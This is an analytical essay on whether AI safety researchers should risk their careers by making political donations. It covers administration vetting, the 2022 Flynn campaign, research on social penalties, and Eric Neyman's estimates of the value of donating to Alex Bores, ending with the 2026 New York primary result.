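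In March 2026, Fox News reported on the political backgrounds of Anthropic employees, whom it named. It said that Sarah Heck, the new head of public policy, had worked on the National Security Council under Obama and used the hashtag #DumpTrump in a 2020 post, and that conservatives including Katie Miller, the wife of a senior White House adviser, had criticized her promotion. It also described other employees' past work for Democratic politicians and chief executive Dario Amodei's donations to Democrats, and listed several Republicans among the company's staff and advisers. Heck's case shows that an old post can embarrass an employer years later, though Fox reported no lost job or contract as a result.

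Officials came closer to citing an individual's politics in June, during the dispute over Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company made matters worse by enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a radical Democrat. But the expert's politics were a minor grievance. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, officials complained mainly that about 50 organisations had received access to a powerful model without being on the government-approved list, that one of them was a South Korean telecoms company with suspected links to China, and that Amazon had then found a security flaw. Any company would have been in trouble over these complaints, though a person close to Anthropic disputed part of the account.

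Valerie Wirtschafter, a guest on Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?*, gave politics more weight. She thought the White House saw Anthropic as "Biden administration coded", and pointed to Amodei's absence from Trump's inauguration, the company's opposition to federal limits on state AI laws, and its funding of political groups that shared that position. These are all acts of the company or its chief executive, so even on her reading, an ordinary engineer's donation would have added little to that impression.

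How much a political donation adds to the risk for colleagues depends on what critics can already find. Another $3,500 would raise the Anthropic total on Transformer's tracker by less than a tenth of one percent. At a ten-person institute that briefs both parties and has no donation history, the same $3,500 could be the only partisan donation on record, and an opponent could cite it every time the institute testified. Nobody seems to have documented such a case, but the risk to colleagues is probably higher at such an institute than at a company whose reputation is already settled.

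### The Flynn campaign of 2022

The movement's best-known electoral failure involved much larger sums. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, lost the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the movement's most prominent donor at the time, paid for a super PAC to support him. Puck's *Inside S.B.F.'s $12 Million Long Shot* reports that no single outside group had ever spent as much on one House primary, and that Bankman-Fried had never met Flynn.

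Many local voters reacted with suspicion. Flynn had grown up in Oregon, but he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, and the money made him look like an outsider's project. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) quotes one constituent who called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another who took him for a Russian bot. In a poll reported by The Hill, 26% of the district's voters viewed him unfavourably, compared with 7% for Andrea Salinas. Salinas won, and Flynn came second.

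People inside the movement disagreed about what to learn from this. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* treats second place as encouraging, because Flynn had several handicaps that a later candidate could avoid. It guesses that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a decent chance of reaching Congress if they committed to a local community and practised the right skills. One defeat is weak evidence for that guess. The post's other lesson, that experience and a track record matter even for a candidate with heavy super PAC support, fits the local reaction much better.

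The backlash against Flynn is well documented, but its effect on anyone else is harder to determine. FTX collapsed six months after the primary, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, which damaged the movement's reputation far more than a lost election could. An official who distrusts effective altruists today may be reacting to the fraud, the election spending or neither. The campaign is also a poor guide to what happens when many people give capped sums in their own names to a politician with a legislative record, because Oregon voters objected to one billionaire's spending on a candidate they didn't know.

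### Funders who stay out, and the case for a visible bloc

Large funders have said little in public about avoiding elections to protect their reputations. The closest thing to an explanation is a comment on Neyman's follow-up post, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, by someone outside Coefficient Giving. The commenter's "possibly mistaken" understanding is that the organisation's political arms rarely give to candidates, largely because damage to its reputation could harm the other causes it supports.

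Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million for Public First Action, a nonpartisan group that favours AI safeguards, and specified that neither this nor the first $20 million may be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction may protect the company less than it hoped, since Wirtschafter described Anthropic's political giving simply as donations to PACs.

The people behind an institution may also make partisan donations of their own, even when the institution itself shows restraint. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's work, reportedly gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. Fox News counted the donation against Anthropic because he had also invested in the company. Ordinary staff at a grantee would gain little from avoiding partisan activity themselves if critics judge them by their funder.

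The same commenter argued that openly giving $1 million to support Bores would help Coefficient Giving's reputation, because left-wing critics accuse AI safety groups of secretly serving the AI industry. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, had complained of the movement's "coziness around AI development" but liked Bores. The industry was spending heavily to defeat Bores, so publicly supporting him would be hard to reconcile with the accusation. Another commenter pointed out that such a gift could not legally go to a campaign and would have to go through a super PAC. The first commenter later grew less sure, since the funder's involvement might turn those same critics against Bores, with the donor's reputation affecting the candidate as it had with Flynn.

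Transformer argues more broadly for visible giving by employees. Because campaigns prize hard money, a few hundred AI researchers who each give the legal maximum may gain more influence than their total suggests. The reasoning about money is sound, but there is little evidence that such a bloc changes what politicians do. The closest precedent is the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which, according to Neyman, frightened Congress away from crypto regulation by helping to defeat Katie Porter in a 2024 Senate race. But Fairshake did that with attack ads, and researchers who donate to a friendly candidate pose no such threat to politicians.

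A bloc of donors needs to be visible, and each filing makes it visible by naming the donor's employer. A candidate can see that dozens of people at one company care about AI law, but an opponent can also see which party they favour. The donations benefit the candidate and the cause, but they may also hurt the prospects of colleagues who never gave and who want to work for an administration of the other party. Donors at a large AI company can do little to prevent this, though a donor at a small policy institute could ask colleagues before giving.

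## The arguments that the costs are overstated

Some people in the AI safety debate think that fear for their careers stops far too many people from donating. Marcus Abramovitch put this bluntly in a comment on Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, published on 20 October 2025. He agreed with nearly all of Neyman's reasons for donating, but thought that effective altruists were "far too paranoid" about the risk to their careers. He argued that nobody looks up donations, that a gift to somebody like Bores is easy to defend, and that people forget. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, published the same day, takes the risk more seriously, but its author also worries that people will be too cautious.

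### Whether anyone looks

Abramovitch asks readers whether they have ever checked the political donations of their closest friends, their family or someone they were hiring. Most people haven't, and he infers that nobody has checked their donations either. He is probably right about friends, neighbours and most private employers. A commenter on *Considerations* likewise struggled to imagine how a few $3,500 donations to AI safety candidates could cause trouble for someone who wasn't going into politics.

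Psychologists have found that people overestimate how much others notice about them, which they call the spotlight effect. In the best-known experiment, which Thomas Gilovich and colleagues published in 2000, students put on a T-shirt showing the singer Barry Manilow, which they were expected to find embarrassing, and walked into a room of other students. They guessed that about half the people in the room could say who was on the shirt, but only about a quarter could.

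A commenter, Dicentra, replied that Abramovitch's first claim was "irresponsible advice" for anyone who might seriously consider entering government. Dicentra had spoken to people in government who agreed that the Trump administration was illegally checking applicants' records of support for Democrats, and thought the practice might well intensify. Dicentra also pointed out that people who hire for some government posts are legally required to run background checks, so looking into a stranger's past is a normal part of their work, although these checks are not supposed to cover donations.

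This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the other reports of screening. It also shows the weak step in Abramovitch's inference, which is to predict what a vetter will do from how rarely most people check donations. Unlike the people in the T-shirt experiment, who had no reason to look at the shirt, a vetter with an applicant's name and a searchable database has a reason to look, and one search is enough.

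Nine days later Abramovitch retreated from the claim by "maybe 20% or so". He still thought very few people should avoid donating, but he now relied more on the argument that people far overestimate their odds of moving into a government role, especially within the next three years. He added that even if the Trump administration refused to hire anyone who had ever donated to a Democrat, it would be the first to do so, and donors shouldn't assume such screening will become common.

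*Considerations* agrees that the practice is new but says that future administrations might copy it. One administration's behaviour is weak evidence either way. For somebody who gave to Bores, though, the risk comes mainly from Republican administrations that continue the screening, since a Democratic one would have little reason to object. Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* still asked donors to be mindful of the possible harm to their careers.

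### Whether a good explanation helps

Abramovitch's second argument is that donors have a good answer if someone asks about the donation. They can say that existential risk from AI is one of their top priorities and that Bores was one of the few politicians taking it seriously at the time. If Bores later does something bad, they can say they were wrong about him. Dicentra did not dispute this argument.

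Experimental evidence suggests that giving a good reason for an unpopular political act softens the reaction to it. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) gave liberals the chance to post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police. The liberals were more willing to post it when the wording implied that they had first read credible scientific evidence for their position. CEPR's summary of the research, *Rationales and social cover*, describes a second experiment in which other liberals judged someone who had publicly opposed defunding. When the tweet included the rationale, they thought the person less racially prejudiced and were less likely to deny them a $1 bonus.

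In these experiments, the audience saw the reason together with the act, whereas a donor can give a reason only to somebody who asks. An interviewer, a colleague or a journalist may ask, but a vetter cutting a long list of names probably won't.

The explanation may not satisfy a vetter who does ask, because ties to AI safety can also count against an applicant. It should work better with a Republican official who is also worried about AI, or with a private employer who only wants to know that the applicant isn't a zealot.

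Commenters on *Considerations* discussed whether vetters might learn to recognise donors of this kind without asking them. One suggested that a donation would count much less against someone if people who care about a single issue commonly gave to candidates of both parties, except perhaps under an administration as focused on loyalty as the current one. Someone replied that this would never become common, because most people care more about their party than about any one issue. But it may not have to be common. Someone also commented that it would be enough for one prominent media outlet to notice that the same few hundred people keep donating to candidates with particular views on AI. The commenter thought that people in Washington already recognised the group, though "arguably in a bad way". The pattern will still look partisan as long as the best-known recipients are Democrats such as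 Bores and Scott Wiener.

### JD Vance and the claim that people forget

Abramovitch's third argument is that donations and political statements soon stop mattering, if they ever mattered. His example is Vice President JD Vance, who once called Trump an idiot and "cultural heroin", described himself as a "Never Trump" guy, and said Trump might be "America's Hitler". Abramovitch adds that other Trump appointees have said similar things. If such insults didn't keep Vance from the vice presidency, a $3,500 donation to a New York legislator seems unlikely to keep an engineer out of the Commerce Department.

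But Abramovitch chose an example, Vance, who recovered. To know how likely a critic is to recover, one would have to count the Republicans who attacked Trump in 2016 and later wanted a job from him, and how many of them got one. Nobody in this debate has offered such a count. The people who failed are also harder to find, since people the vetters reject rarely become famous examples.

In February 2017 Trump rejected Elliott Abrams, a foreign policy official under earlier Republican presidents, for deputy secretary of state, reportedly after learning that Abrams had criticised him during the campaign. Two years later the administration made Abrams its special envoy for Venezuela. His case suggests that the penalty for such criticism can fade, but he still missed out on a more senior job, and few applicants have decades of experience to help them get back into government.

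Opponents and journalists repeated Vance's past remarks about Trump when he ran for the Senate and again when he ran for vice president. He recovered because he publicly said he had been wrong, became one of Trump's most useful defenders, and won Trump's endorsement. The donor in Abramovitch's second argument instead stands by the gift. A researcher who still thinks Bores was right about AI could not honestly do what Vance did, and would have much less to offer a president.

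Trump also chose Vance himself. An applicant for an ordinary appointment has to get past staff who may lack the authority or the motivation to overlook a bad record. The Vance example shows that a hostile record doesn't always end a person's chances. It should reassure somebody whom an administration badly wants to hire, but it is weak evidence about the chances of a replaceable applicant. The second-hand story of the old $25 donation, if true, contradicts the claim that such things quickly stop mattering.

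### Research on expected and actual penalties

*Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant research on whether people exaggerate the penalties for political disloyalty. It reports ten studies with 4,535 participants, all in the United States. In the first, 500 Democrats and Republicans considered a switch to the other party's position on abortion, immigration or guns. Half predicted how a member of their own party would react if they switched, and the other half reported how they would react to a fellow party member who switched. Both groups rated from 1 to 7 how much the person who switched would be excluded, ignored, rejected, disrespected and criticised.

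A later study tested the same thing on people who had met. The researchers paired 278 participants with someone from their own party who shared their view on an issue, and had each pair chat online for five minutes. One member of each pair then learned that the other had softened their view by one point on a seven-point scale. Of the 139 people who predicted their partner's reaction, 110 expected a harsher one than the partner reported, 22 expected a milder one, and 7 were exactly right.

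| What the person did | Participants | Average penalty expected | Average penalty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on abortion, immigration or guns | 500 | 3.95 | 2.59 |
| Softened a view slightly, after a live chat | 278 | 3.14 | 2.02 |
| Changed their mind on an issue presented as partisan | 596 across both versions | 4.42 | 2.74 |
| Changed their mind on an issue presented as non-partisan | | 3.13 | 2.10 |

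People may have reported mild reactions because they wanted to seem tolerant, so the researchers also let participants in the paired study act on their feelings. About 19% of predictors expected their partner to ask for a different partner on the next task, but only 8% of partners did. Predictors also expected their partner to keep 5.7 cents of a ten-cent bonus, and the partners kept 5.2. The gap between predictions and reactions was about 1.1 standard deviations on the questionnaire and about 0.4 for the money, so the questionnaire may exaggerate the effect. However, a separate study designed to reduce the wish to look tolerant still found that people overestimated others' reactions.

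Spelman and colleagues think that people overestimate the penalty because they expect to look more disloyal than they do. Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* (2026) reports that, in one study, participants who had really changed their minds expected significantly less rejection because they had first listed things they had done for their party. This explanation is less secure than the finding that people overestimate the penalty, because one study testing it did not fully replicate an earlier result. Among 131 people who had changed their minds in the past year, those who expected harsher reactions were only somewhat more likely to keep quiet, with a correlation of about 0.2.

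The findings apply fairly well to a donor who worries about how their own side will react. A Democrat at a safety nonprofit who gives to a Republican supporter of AI regulation probably expects more disapproval from friends and colleagues than they will get. But Spelman told Kellogg Insight that dissent does have real consequences, and his team cites other experiments in which partisans penalised members of their own party for being open to the other side's views.

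Ordinary participants are a poor guide to how a vetting officer behaves. They judged members of their own party, most of whom they barely knew, and nobody had told them to screen for loyalty. A Trump appointee reading about a donation to Bores is judging somebody who helped the other party, and loses little by turning that person down if there are other good applicants.

Even if the average penalty is low, an applicant can also face a substantial risk when any one of several people can block them. In the paired study, about 8% of participants dropped their partner after a friendly chat and the smallest possible change of view. If five people could each veto an applicant, and each independently did so 8% of the time, the applicant would be rejected about a third of the time. This is only an illustration, because some of those participants may have wanted a new partner for other reasons.

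Caution about donating could also spread through pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt a norm but follow it because they think everyone else accepts it. The standard example is Prentice and Miller's 1993 study of Princeton undergraduates' attitudes to drinking on campus. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds published psychology studies so that AI systems can simulate the participants, summarises three surveys from the study, with 468 students in total. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. In a survey about a keg ban, those who felt that their views differed from other students' were less likely to act on them and felt more alienated from the university.

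Something similar could be true of political giving in AI safety. Many people might be happy for their colleagues to donate but assume those colleagues would think it reckless. No one seems to have checked, though a short survey could ask people how they would react to a colleague's donation and how they think others would react. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on conformity among AI agents, notes in its review of research on humans that such misperceptions can last a long time and then collapse suddenly once people learn how many others share their doubts. A few visible donors might therefore quickly change what the field considers normal, though they would not change what the White House considers acceptable.

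### Waiting to be called

Some technical people with no plan to enter government avoid donating in case somebody one day offers them an influential job. *Considerations* calls this "the wrong mental model of how things work". It argues that the most influential opportunities in Washington come to people who already have connections and a reputation there. Nearly everyone its author knows who was brought into a good government role had first tried to become established in policy circles.

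People often cite Dean Ball, who became a White House adviser on AI in 2025, as an example of someone who was brought in from outside. The author replies that Ball had written prolifically about policy, had a great network, and had worked at three conservative or free-market institutions: the Manhattan Institute, the Hoover Institution and the Mercatus Center. That career did not keep his options open for a Democratic administration. He got the job by committing to one side, which is the opposite of what people do when they avoid donating out of caution.

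The author thinks people can become established in only six to twelve months, and that they can do it part-time while keeping their current job. If so, a researcher who wants to work in government should start now, and one who would never start gains little from having no donations on record.

There may also be very few jobs to wait for. The author expects, with 80% confidence, that between one and five people will need to step into such a senior government role. The author finds it hard to imagine that more than 40 people, about 5% of those qualified, would ever be crucial while the government was still selective in its hiring. These guesses imply a pool of about 800 qualified people, most of whom would be protecting their eligibility for a job that somebody else will fill. This supports Abramovitch's revised argument about inflated odds. Neyman also thinks the typical technical safety researcher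 has at most about a one-in-ten chance of ever seeking a federal job.

The author concludes that a few strong candidates should still hold off on donating so that the field has backups. These are the top 5% of technical people by suitability for such work, or the top 30% among the very senior. Anyone well below that level can stop worrying, provided they judge their own suitability correctly, which the author believes people can do in advance.

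However, this argument doesn't account for changes of plan. A researcher who donates $7,000 in 2025 and decides in 2028 to spend a year getting established in Washington will still have the donation on record. Not donating would have protected their chance to make that move, which matters even if they never get an unsolicited job offer. This benefits young people, whose plans change often, but is worth much less to a 45-year-old engineer who has never wanted to leave research.

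The author also makes exceptions for people who are very senior or who deeply share the administration's politics. Paul Christiano and Collin Burns fit the first exception, as the Commerce Department chose both for its AI testing centre after careers mainly in AI research. Heads of research teams therefore have more reason to think they might be asked to serve in government.

In an emergency, or if the government took over the AI companies, it might recruit many researchers quickly. The author expects that it would overlook things that disqualify people today, as it did when J. Robert Oppenheimer joined the Manhattan Project despite his known ties to the Communist Party. But experts told the author that the government might want to hire many people and still not relax its requirements. Like Vance, Oppenheimer is also a selective example. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had to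 overrule security officers to get him cleared, and the government revoked his clearance in 1954.

### Memorable losses and claims of neutrality

A lost job is easy to picture, and the person who lost it can talk about it for years, but nobody can show what one donation changed when it only slightly raised a candidate's chance of winning. *Considerations* raises the concern that people therefore give too much weight to the harm to their careers. Stories such as those in *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, about people whose tiny donations ruled them out of jobs, are memorable partly because the loss was so large compared with the donation.

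People seem to form distorted impressions of political life from its most visible conflicts. *Americans misperceive the frequency and format of political debate* (Bailey, White and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies with 2,985 participants, which found that people most often debate family members and good friends, and often feel positive afterwards. A representative sample of 1,991 Americans overestimated how often others debate. The researchers suggest that social media and high-profile arguments distort people's picture of debate. They didn't study careers, so their findings only make it more plausible that a few bad stories could mislead donors.

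Many career losses, however, are never talked about, so the stories people hear could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. The vividness of those stories is a good reason to distrust a gut feeling about the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

The same author is sceptical of the many people who say they must stay neutral even though they don't plan to enter government. They seem to be neutral mainly when it saves them money or trouble. The author never sees them urging others in similar positions to stay neutral, as one would expect if neutrality mattered so much to their work. Some of them may be using neutrality as a respectable excuse to avoid giving up $7,000.

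It can make sense to be strict about donations and relaxed about everything else, if the author is right that vetters give donations the most weight. Someone who criticises politicians at dinner but never donates may simply understand what vetters check. A better test is whether the person can say who would treat them differently because of a donation. An analyst who briefs congressional staff from both parties probably can, but a researcher who publishes only technical papers may struggle to.

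### Giving in to a threat

*Considerations* mentions in passing that strong versions of the career concern "might be a little like giving into blackmail". Its author is very sympathetic to people who would ignore the concern for this reason, but leaves the question aside. The argument is that an administration which punishes people for supporting its opponents benefits if they stop donating, and people who donate anyway deny it that benefit. If everyone who might one day want a federal job avoids supporting Democratic candidates, the administration weakens those candidates without rejecting a single applicant. The next administration would then have a reason to do the same.

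This argument depends on why the administration screens applicants. A blackmailer makes threats to change what victims do, and has no reason to threaten people known never to pay. But the administration may screen donors simply because it wants loyal staff, in which case it would keep screening whether or not AI researchers donated. Most descriptions of the screening fit this motive better, since the vetters are choosing among applicants and nobody has publicly warned researchers not to donate.

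Defiance could still make screening more harmful to an administration if it left too few qualified people to hire, which some policy people say is already a problem for certain posts. If nearly everyone with a deep understanding of AI had donated to Democrats, the White House would have to choose between expertise and a record free of Democratic donations. But it might choose the clean record, leaving the public with a less competent official. A single donor also has almost no effect on this choice, yet bears all the harm to their own career. The threat argument is therefore strongest for a large group acting together, or for someone who objects on principle to letting a government influence their politics and will accept the harm to their career.

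### Whether caution itself puts employers off

One commenter on *Considerations* suggested that its advice might backfire. The commenter thought that reading a long analysis of career risks and then deciding not to support a candidate one likes seemed like typical Democratic behaviour, and that some people on the right might dislike such image-consciousness more than the donation itself. The commenter cited Richard Hanania, a controversial writer who has gained a large readership and some influence on the right without censoring himself.

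Another commenter objected that neither party's administration would be likely to appoint Hanania to anything, and that his turn against Trump had probably reduced his influence on the right. One unusual writer is also weak evidence against many reports of people losing jobs over their donations and opinions. The same critic insisted that most elected Republicans and their staff think about their careers as carefully as Democrats do. The exceptions are better known, so it is easy to overestimate how common they are. The critic also denied that a careful applicant would put off federal hiring managers.

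The first commenter then narrowed the claim. People who hold back from donating because of a forum post might be less likely than others to get a prominent job in a Republican administration, but perhaps only because people who reason this way fit in badly there, and donating wouldn't change that. The commenter was also unsure whether any such effect was large compared with the benefit of quietly following the advice, and did not strongly recommend against following it.

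An employer usually can't see this kind of caution. Somebody who chose not to donate after weeks of thought has the same record as somebody who has never thought about politics. Only people who discuss their reasoning under their own names, or bring it up in an interview, run the risk the commenter describes. At most, that risk is a reason to be discreet about the decision.

### Who can rely on these arguments

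Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared *Considerations* on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that the direct effects of large donations strongly outweigh the personal downsides for almost everyone. His view is most convincing for technical researchers who don't lead a team and have no serious interest in moving to Washington. Few people with power over their careers will look up their donations, and those who do will probably accept the explanation. The researchers would probably never have sought the government jobs they might lose the chance to get.

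People who are already applying for government jobs, or who work in policy and expect to apply, can't rely on the same reasoning. They will meet the few people who do check, and they have already begun to build the standing in Washington that makes an offer realistic. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman makes an exception for a junior policy researcher who objects so strongly to the Trump administration that working in it would be difficult. He thinks this person should probably donate, because they would be unlikely to suit a policy role under Trump even with a clean record.

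The heads of important safety teams are harder to advise, and Neyman calls their case borderline. They are more likely than their staff to be offered a senior post without having worked in Washington, and vetters would examine them more closely if they got an offer. Their decision depends on how much good they would do in such a post, and none of these arguments includes an estimate of that.

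## What a donation to a candidate achieves

To decide whether a donation is worth a risk to their career, a donor needs a rough idea of what the money achieves. Eric Neyman published the most detailed estimate for an AI safety candidate, Alex Bores, on 20 October 2025, the day Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Neyman first estimated how much a donation would raise Bores's chance of winning, and then how much good a win would do. He considered the two estimates equally important but thought the first was much more precise.

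### The price of a percentage point

The district is so Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary almost certainly takes the seat. Extra votes therefore matter only if Bores would otherwise have narrowly lost the primary. Neyman priced them in four steps:

1. He guessed that Micah Lasher, a state legislator and the favourite, would get about 35% of the vote, Bores 25%, city council member Erik Bottcher 15%, and other candidates the rest. He then modelled how far the real shares might stray from these guesses. Bores lost by less than one percentage point 1.45% of the time. With about 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, so Neyman put the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.
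2. He assumed that $300 of advertising would win Bores one more vote. An extra $300,000 would then bring in 1,000 votes and raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which works out at about $190,000 per point.
3. Early money helps a campaign before anyone spends it, because politicians and unions prefer to endorse someone who looks able to win, and possible rivals may stay out. Neyman counted a dollar given in 2025 as worth two given in 2026, and a dollar given on launch day as worth two and a half. This cut the price to about $95,000 per point, or $75,000 on launch day.
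4. A candidate who raises more may also provoke more spending by hostile super PACs. Neyman took off 10% for this, which gave his final prices of $85,000 per point on launch day and $105,000 later in 2025.

On these figures, giving the legal maximum of $7,000 on launch day raised Bores's chance of winning by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point. Neyman thought there was only a 50% chance that the true launch-day price of a full percentage point was between $40,000 and $170,000.

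Only the expected turnout came from past elections. For the $300 per vote, Neyman started with a rule of thumb that a vote in an ordinary primary costs $100, which he based on intuition and on numbers he had heard experts mention casually. He tripled it because he expected a lot of money in such a wealthy district and because advertising in New York is expensive. He admitted that he had no good source and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Political operatives had told him that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He chose the low end because fundraisers have a reason to make giving sound urgent.

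Neyman also advised people who could afford it to give $7,000 instead of $3,500. The second $3,500 is for the general election, and the campaign has to return it if the candidate loses the primary. Until then, it adds to the fundraising totals that impress possible endorsers. Neyman put Bores's chance of winning at 20%, so he estimated that a donor had an 80% chance of getting this half back. The refund can be slow, and one commenter recalled a losing campaign that didn't contact donors about it until nine months after the primary.

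### Research on what campaign money buys

Political scientists tend to doubt the power of money more than campaign staff do, but their doubts mostly concern general elections. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. They concluded that the best estimate of its effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Most voters in a general election follow their party. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where the candidates all belong to the same party and many voters know little about them. A commenter on Neyman's post makes a similar distinction and guesses that a vote in a close general election costs about $2,500.

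Strong candidates both raise more money and win more votes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of money. Steven Levitt's 1994 study of House elections avoided this problem by comparing races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. It found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a candidate less than 0.33% of the vote. In a district where 200,000 people vote, that is at most 660 votes for about $250,000 in today's money, or at least $380 per vote. Neyman's figure of $300 therefore seems slightly optimistic but not absurd, especially as money should buy more votes in a primary.

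The timing of a donation also matters. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to let them randomise where and when it first ran its television advertisements. The advertisements clearly raised support for Perry, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Early donations therefore do little good if the campaign spends them on early advertising. Neyman's case for them depends on endorsements and on discouraging rivals. Adam Bonica's research on congressional primaries gives him some support, since it found that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins. But candidates who raise a lot early usually have other strengths, so an extra dollar may achieve less than that pattern suggests.

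### What a win would be worth

For the second half of the estimate, Neyman asked how much Bores's election would reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. He multiplied four numbers:

- 5 percentage points, the difference he thought it would make to existential risk if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI instead of unwise ones
- 10%, the share of the government's influence on this that belongs to Congress
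- 2%, how much better Congress would handle AI with Bores in it
- 2, because he expected about half of Bores's impact to come from outside Congress, for example from a later cabinet post

The result is 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Neyman described several ways one member might have such an effect. Congress passes a budget of about $7 trillion a year, and a member who put AI safety first might get $1 billion for it included. Bores could also shape broader AI bills, or sponsor a major safety law if the politics changed, perhaps under a new president in 2029. Neyman gave him a 4% chance of later becoming a senator, 4% of reaching the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president.

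All four numbers are personal judgements, and an error in any of them changes the result proportionally. The 5 points and the 2% are the most open to disagreement, because no election or experiment provides evidence about them. Someone who used 1 point and 0.5% instead would get 1 in 100,000, a twentieth of Neyman's figure. By comparison, Neyman thought his price for a vote could be off by a factor of two.

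A commenter used the estimate to calculate the cost of reducing existential risk. On Neyman's figures, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point costs $4 million to $5 million in launch-day donations. The commenter had seen $100 million described as the most a good bet would cost for that reduction. With the more pessimistic figures above, the cost would be about $85 million, just under that limit. The case for giving on launch day can therefore hold even if the estimate is far off, but only for people who accept that one legislator's effect on human survival can be estimated this way.

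The 2% should also measure how much better Bores would be than whoever would otherwise hold the seat. That turned out to be Lasher, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, Bores's AI safety law, and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. When *The New Yorker* asked Bores for a policy disagreement with Lasher, he could not name one. The two would probably vote alike on most AI bills. Bores's advantages were his master's degree in computer science, his grasp of the details and his willingness to use political capital on AI. These would matter much more if Congress were writing a serious AI law than if he were only voting on other members' bills.

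Another commenter worried that Bores would resist a ban on frontier AI development more firmly than an average Democrat. The commenter thinks humanity's best hope is to ban such development until it can be made safe. Bores had written that being pro-safety was the pro-innovation position, and had spoken approvingly of public money for a new AI research lab in New York, though the commenter conceded that politicians often have to say such things. For a donor who wants a ban, the risk that Bores would resist it could outweigh the benefit of moderate rules.

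### The April revision

Bores soon faced better-funded opposition than Neyman had allowed for. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it named Bores its main target. By April 2026 it had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him, according to Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*.

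By then Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, which matched the prediction markets. But he now expected a $3,500 donation to bring in about five votes, down from twelve, and to raise the chance of victory by only a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is nearly $350,000 per percentage point, about four times the launch-day cost.

On launch day, $3,500 had been worth about 0.04 points. Three changes account for the difference. The donation no longer helped the campaign look strong early on, which divided its value by about 2.5. The race had stayed close, so extra votes were more likely to decide it, which multiplied the value by about 1.5. Far more money had also come in than Neyman expected, and he had become slightly more sceptical of campaign spending generally, which together divided the value by 2.5 again. Giving to a candidate can therefore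 become less valuable even as their prospects improve.

Neyman still rated donating to the campaign above any other donation then available for making AI go well, partly because he thought a win had become more valuable. In his view, a win would make Leading the Future look weak to other legislators, and the publicity had made Bores more likely to lead House Democrats on AI and to reach higher office.

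Neyman ranked Scott Wiener's campaign in San Francisco second. In October he had already slightly preferred Bores, because he was more confident that Bores would keep prioritizing AI safety. He recommended giving the full $7,000 to Wiener but only $3,500 to Bores, because the second $3,500 could help Wiener in a competitive general election. Under California's top-two system, all candidates run in one primary and the top two advance to November regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other, as often happens in a city as Democratic as San Francisco.

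### The result

Lasher beat Bores on 23 June 2026 by 41,940 votes to 37,637, or 38.9% to 34.9%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.9%. Lasher won the seat in November.

Reports of the outside spending differ widely. The most reliable figures are in the super PACs' own filings with the Federal Election Commission, but those filed on 10 June stop two weeks before the vote. Think Big, a Leading the Future affiliate that opposed Bores, reported a running total of $6,463,163 in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). On the other side, Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, which supports AI safeguards, reported $3,904,459 in its own *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

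Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists other groups that backed Bores, including one called You Can Push Back, which had spent $1.9 million by early June. After the vote, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted only the Public First network on Bores's side, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted all the super PACs that favour AI safety.

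| Source | Period | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | To early June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million |
| FEC filings by one super PAC on each side | To 9 June | $3.9 million | $6.5 million |
| NOTUS | Whole race | About $13 million | About $8 million |
| Rogelberg | Whole race | $19 million | $8 million |

The different groups and dates explain part of the gap, and both sides spent heavily in the last fortnight. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' election spending, lists several purchases by Jobs and Democracy PAC on 15 June for exactly $294,142 each. If some of these are repeat reports of one purchase, totals that include them all will be too high. According to every source that covers the whole race, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also spent $10 million supporting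 Lasher.

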